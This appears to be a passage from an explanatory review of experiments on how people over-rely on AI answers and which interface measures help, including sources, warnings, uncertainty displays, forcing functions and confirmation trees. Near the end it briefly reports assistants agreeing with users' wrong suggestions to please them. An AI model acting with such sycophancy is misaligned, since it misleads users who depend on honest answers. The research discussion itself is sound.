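It also matters whether a measure addresses inattention or bias. A reminder to check may be enough for someone who accepts a wrong answer because she barely read it. But if someone already reads every answer closely and accepts mainly those that fit her prior beliefs, asking her to read more closely may only help her find fault with the rest. Most of the experiments below asked questions on which participants had no strong views, so they test remedies for inattention much better than remedies for bias.

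### Explanations and sources

Explanations should let users check an AI's reasoning, and sources should let them check its facts against something the AI did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both features on 308 Americans in August 2024. Each participant answered eight difficult two-option questions and saw an answer to each from a fictional AI called "Theta". The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of the answers were wrong. The last column averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

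| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

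Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers were usually the ones participants already found more plausible, and many who agreed had probably made the same mistake themselves. Sources may therefore have offered some protection against false confirmation, but the researchers could not check this because they did not ask participants for their own answers first. The beliefs were also mild, such as a guess about how many South Americans live in Brazil.

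Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. The people who chose to open sources may also have been more careful to begin with. The sources in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots don't always supply sources that good. When a wrong answer came with sources and no explanation, people were more confident in their final answers than when it came with neither (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9).

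People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). One of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so most of the drop from 83% to 70% only offset the harm done by explaining. The contradictions also occurred by chance, in only three explanations, and the questions involved may have differed in other ways.

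### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a notice with two more elaborate measures in a trial with 400 people. Participants answered two logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice that GPT-4o had written earlier, then answered again. On the logic problems, the advice was right half the time.

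One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a disclaimer with a request to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words the model was least certain about highlighted. A fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out the answer. The table gives the results for the logic problems when the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last two columns give d′ (how well people told right advice from wrong) and b (their reluctance to follow advice), as in the previous section.

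| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

On these problems, all three measures lowered overreliance. Highlighting did so mostly by making people more reluctant to follow any advice. Only the disclaimer reliably improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues scored as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

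This success may not be repeated. The disclaimer did not reliably improve appropriate reliance in the jar task. The researchers also made 36 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, so one or two could look reliable by chance. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who see the same notice every day may learn to ignore it.

Some of the overreliance in the logic problems was also harmless. Each problem had five options, and only 36% of first answers were correct, so people who followed wrong advice often exchanged one wrong answer for another. Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

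In the jar task, leaving out the final number made people less likely to move toward the advice at all, even when it was helpful. The share who did so fell from 91% to 67% for helpful advice and from 85% to 57% for unhelpful advice. Participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and some apparently thought it was not worth the trouble.

Other research suggests that general warnings help little. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one study they cite, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail were more promising, and helped people find its errors in three kinds of task.

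The likelihood ratio explains why a specific warning should work better than a general one. A notice that appears beside every answer doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the AI's uncertainty can help if the AI is usually less certain when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and marks 60% of its wrong answers as uncertain but only 15% of its right ones. A wrong answer is then four times as likely to be marked as a right one, so a marked answer has a 50% chance of being right and an unmarked one 89%. If the AI instead marked a third of its right answers and a third of its wrong ones, marked and unmarked answers would be equally likely to be right. Language models often remain confident when they are wrong, which limits how much showing uncertainty can help.

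The amount of detail matters too. In their experiment on medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues varied only how the page showed gpt-4o-mini's uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step of reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
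| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people reliably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People agreed more when each word was marked, but in the trial by Bo and colleagues, a similar display made people follow advice less. The tasks differed, and only Bo and colleagues asked people for a first answer, so it is hard to say why the results conflict.

Showing uncertainty for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but they also checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Similarly, *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that letting people inspect an AI's intermediate steps helped on some hard tasks with misleading advice but did not improve reliance in general.

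These experiments did not test whether people use warnings differently when they dislike an answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that participants became harder to persuade after a warning that ChatGPT favoured the other party, which is a reason to suspect that some people would use a highlighted word as an excuse to reject an answer they dislike.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Researchers call features that do this cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

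Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. Another group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table shows how often they picked the right ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues did not report the figures for questions the AI got right, but we can estimate them from the other two rows.

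| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think reduced the share who followed it from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The estimates in the last row suggest that they also followed correct suggestions slightly less often, which would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. The three forcing functions did not differ reliably, so there was no sign that answering first worked better than waiting.

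Answering before seeing the AI's answer may make a person less likely to defer to it, because she can compare the two, but it may also give her a position to defend. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who saw its findings from the start agreed with it most, including when it was wrong, and their diagnoses improved only marginally. Those who first made a provisional diagnosis rarely changed it when the AI disagreed, though they probably should have done so more often, given the AI's accuracy.

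Whether someone answers before or after seeing the AI's advice should not matter if she follows Bayes' rule, because multiplying her odds by the same two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. But the order can affect real people in two ways. If answering first makes them study the case more closely, they should get better at telling right advice from wrong, so d′ rises. If it only makes them stand by their answer, they reject more advice, both right and wrong, so b rises. That would still help people who defer too much, such as those who accepted invented answers about film trivia, but it would harm people who already reject too much good advice.

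Newer studies have not settled which effect is larger. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and others in which doctors diagnosed patients better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. Each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. At that rate, the most confident people had about a ninth of the odds of the least confident. Confidence usually comes from knowledge as well as commitment to an answer, so this does not show that commitment hardened anyone's belief.

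People may find it especially hard to give up a first answer when something else supports it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions and then saw answers from two AIs. On average, teams with a wrong answer adopted correct AI advice 68% of the time, and 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other was correct, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but two of the three opinions favoured the wrong answer, so a team that thought all three equally reliable would have been right to keep it. To show that commitment to a first answer caused the resistance, the researchers would need a comparison group that saw the same three opinions without having given one of them.

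Forced reflection therefore mainly helps with inattention. It probably counters prior beliefs only if people are told what to think about, as when Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people to consider the opposite result.

### Tools for checking an answer

If people seldom open sources, designers could make checking easier or require it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant asked it one question from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

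Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it to continue, while the rest could choose. A final group had no such tool. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it, which is encouraging given that 61% of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source.

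People who choose to check may already be suspicious, so their lower trust is weak evidence that checking reduces trust. The required check avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. But the assistant always gave false information, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. A better test would include true answers and record whether the tool restored people's trust in them.

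The experiment also measured trust and belief, not reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students, including some who distrusted AI but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and did not judge them. Eight people can't show how common this is, but a tool that only lowers trust would do little to change how much students like these rely on AI.

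A checking tool could correct a prior belief as well as a careless reading, because it brings in evidence from outside the conversation. But people have to use it on answers they like too. Someone who checks only unwelcome answers will find more of the AI's mistakes in those than in welcome ones, and will end up with a biased picture even if the tool is perfect. Requiring a check on every answer would prevent this, but would delay people on every question.

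### Keeping the person's judgment separate

All of these measures leave the user to decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues propose removing that decision, using what they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their shared answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that judgment decides it.

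The next table compares the tree with ordinary advice, assuming that people are right on 70% of two-option cases, an AI is right on 80%, and all their mistakes are unrelated. The figures for ordinary advice use Berger and colleagues' switching rates from the previous section (34% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong).

| First person and AI | Share of cases | Correct with ordinary advice | Correct with the tree |
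|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Only the person right | 14% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 75.4% | 82.6% |

In general, if people are right with probability p and the AI with probability q, the tree is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The three terms are the first three rows of the table. The tree gains most when only the AI is right. The second person has no earlier answer to defend and so reaches the AI's conclusion 70% of the time, about twice as often as people who receive the AI's advice. The tree loses a little when only the first person is right. Someone good enough at judging advice could still beat the tree. For example, a person who followed 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice would be right in 85% of cases.

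In the real data, the tree was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The improvement was largest for people who performed poorly on their own. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, whereas people who received advice rejected wrong answers 80% of the time. People tend to find the same cases hard, so the second person often made the AI's mistake too. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

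Nobody sees any advice in the tree, so a prejudiced official can't accept the AI's answer when it matches a stereotype and dismiss it otherwise. Her prejudice can still affect how she judges the case, but she has only one vote. If the AI disagrees with her, the decision passes to someone who doesn't know which answer came from a machine.

This protection fails when the first official's prejudice is shared. If the second official has it too, the two will outvote an AI that is right. If the AI has learned it, the first official and the AI will agree, and nobody will look at the case again. In the earlier example with shared mistakes, the person and the AI were both wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%, and the tree would accept all of those errors.

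The tree also needs more labour, because a second person had to decide 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come simply from consulting another human. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role. They calculated the tree's results by combining judgments that people had already made alone, so a live trial could turn out differently. People might take less care if they knew someone else would settle disagreements. The tree did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people recognised only slightly better than chance, so a second human opinion was of little use.

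Giving people only part of a problem is another way to keep their judgment independent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's answers made them more accurate on questions the AI got right but brought no real gain on questions it got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same imbalance.

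### What a person can do alone

Someone using a chatbot at home has no interface designer to help her and usually no second judge, but she can write down her own answer, and how sure she is of it, before she asks. Researchers have tested answering first, with the mixed results described above, but have not tested keeping private notes as a habit. Recording her confidence lets her see afterwards how far the AI moved her. If she goes from 60% to 95% sure after one reply that agrees with her, she has treated that reply as almost 13 times as likely if her answer is right as if it is wrong. Few chatbots are reliable enough on hard questions to justify such a large change.

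She can also leave her own view out of the prompt. An AI that does not know what she thinks cannot agree just to please her, so its agreement is better evidence that she is right. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, assistants were less accurate when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulations with eight models in which a doctor's stated reasoning sometimes improved the AI's later advice and sometimes worsened it. Withholding a correct view can therefore make the AI's advice worse. A sensible compromise is to give the AI all the facts and reveal the conclusion only after it has answered. These tests measured the models' answers, not whether users who withhold their views make better decisions.

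Asking for the strongest case against an answer has less direct support. Considering the opposite reduced bias in experiments without AI, and debates between two AIs made people's judgments more accurate, but none of the studies described here tested people who asked one chatbot to argue against its own answer. In the closest study, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 336 people classified the sentiment of texts with an AI's help and could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. A chatbot can also argue persuasively against a true answer, so it is safer to check the facts in its objections than to judge which side sounds better.

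Finally, she can keep a record of what turned out to be true. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned from feedback which advisers to follow, but they received that feedback automatically, and keeping a private record remains untested. She would learn most from cases in which she and the AI disagreed, and she should list different subjects separately, since an AI that corrects grammar well may plan journeys badly. She would need many cases to judge the AI's reliability precisely. If it was right in 15 of 20 disagreements, the true rate at which it is right when they disagree could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. She could also note which answer she hoped for each time, and later check whether she rejected good advice more often when it was unwelcome.
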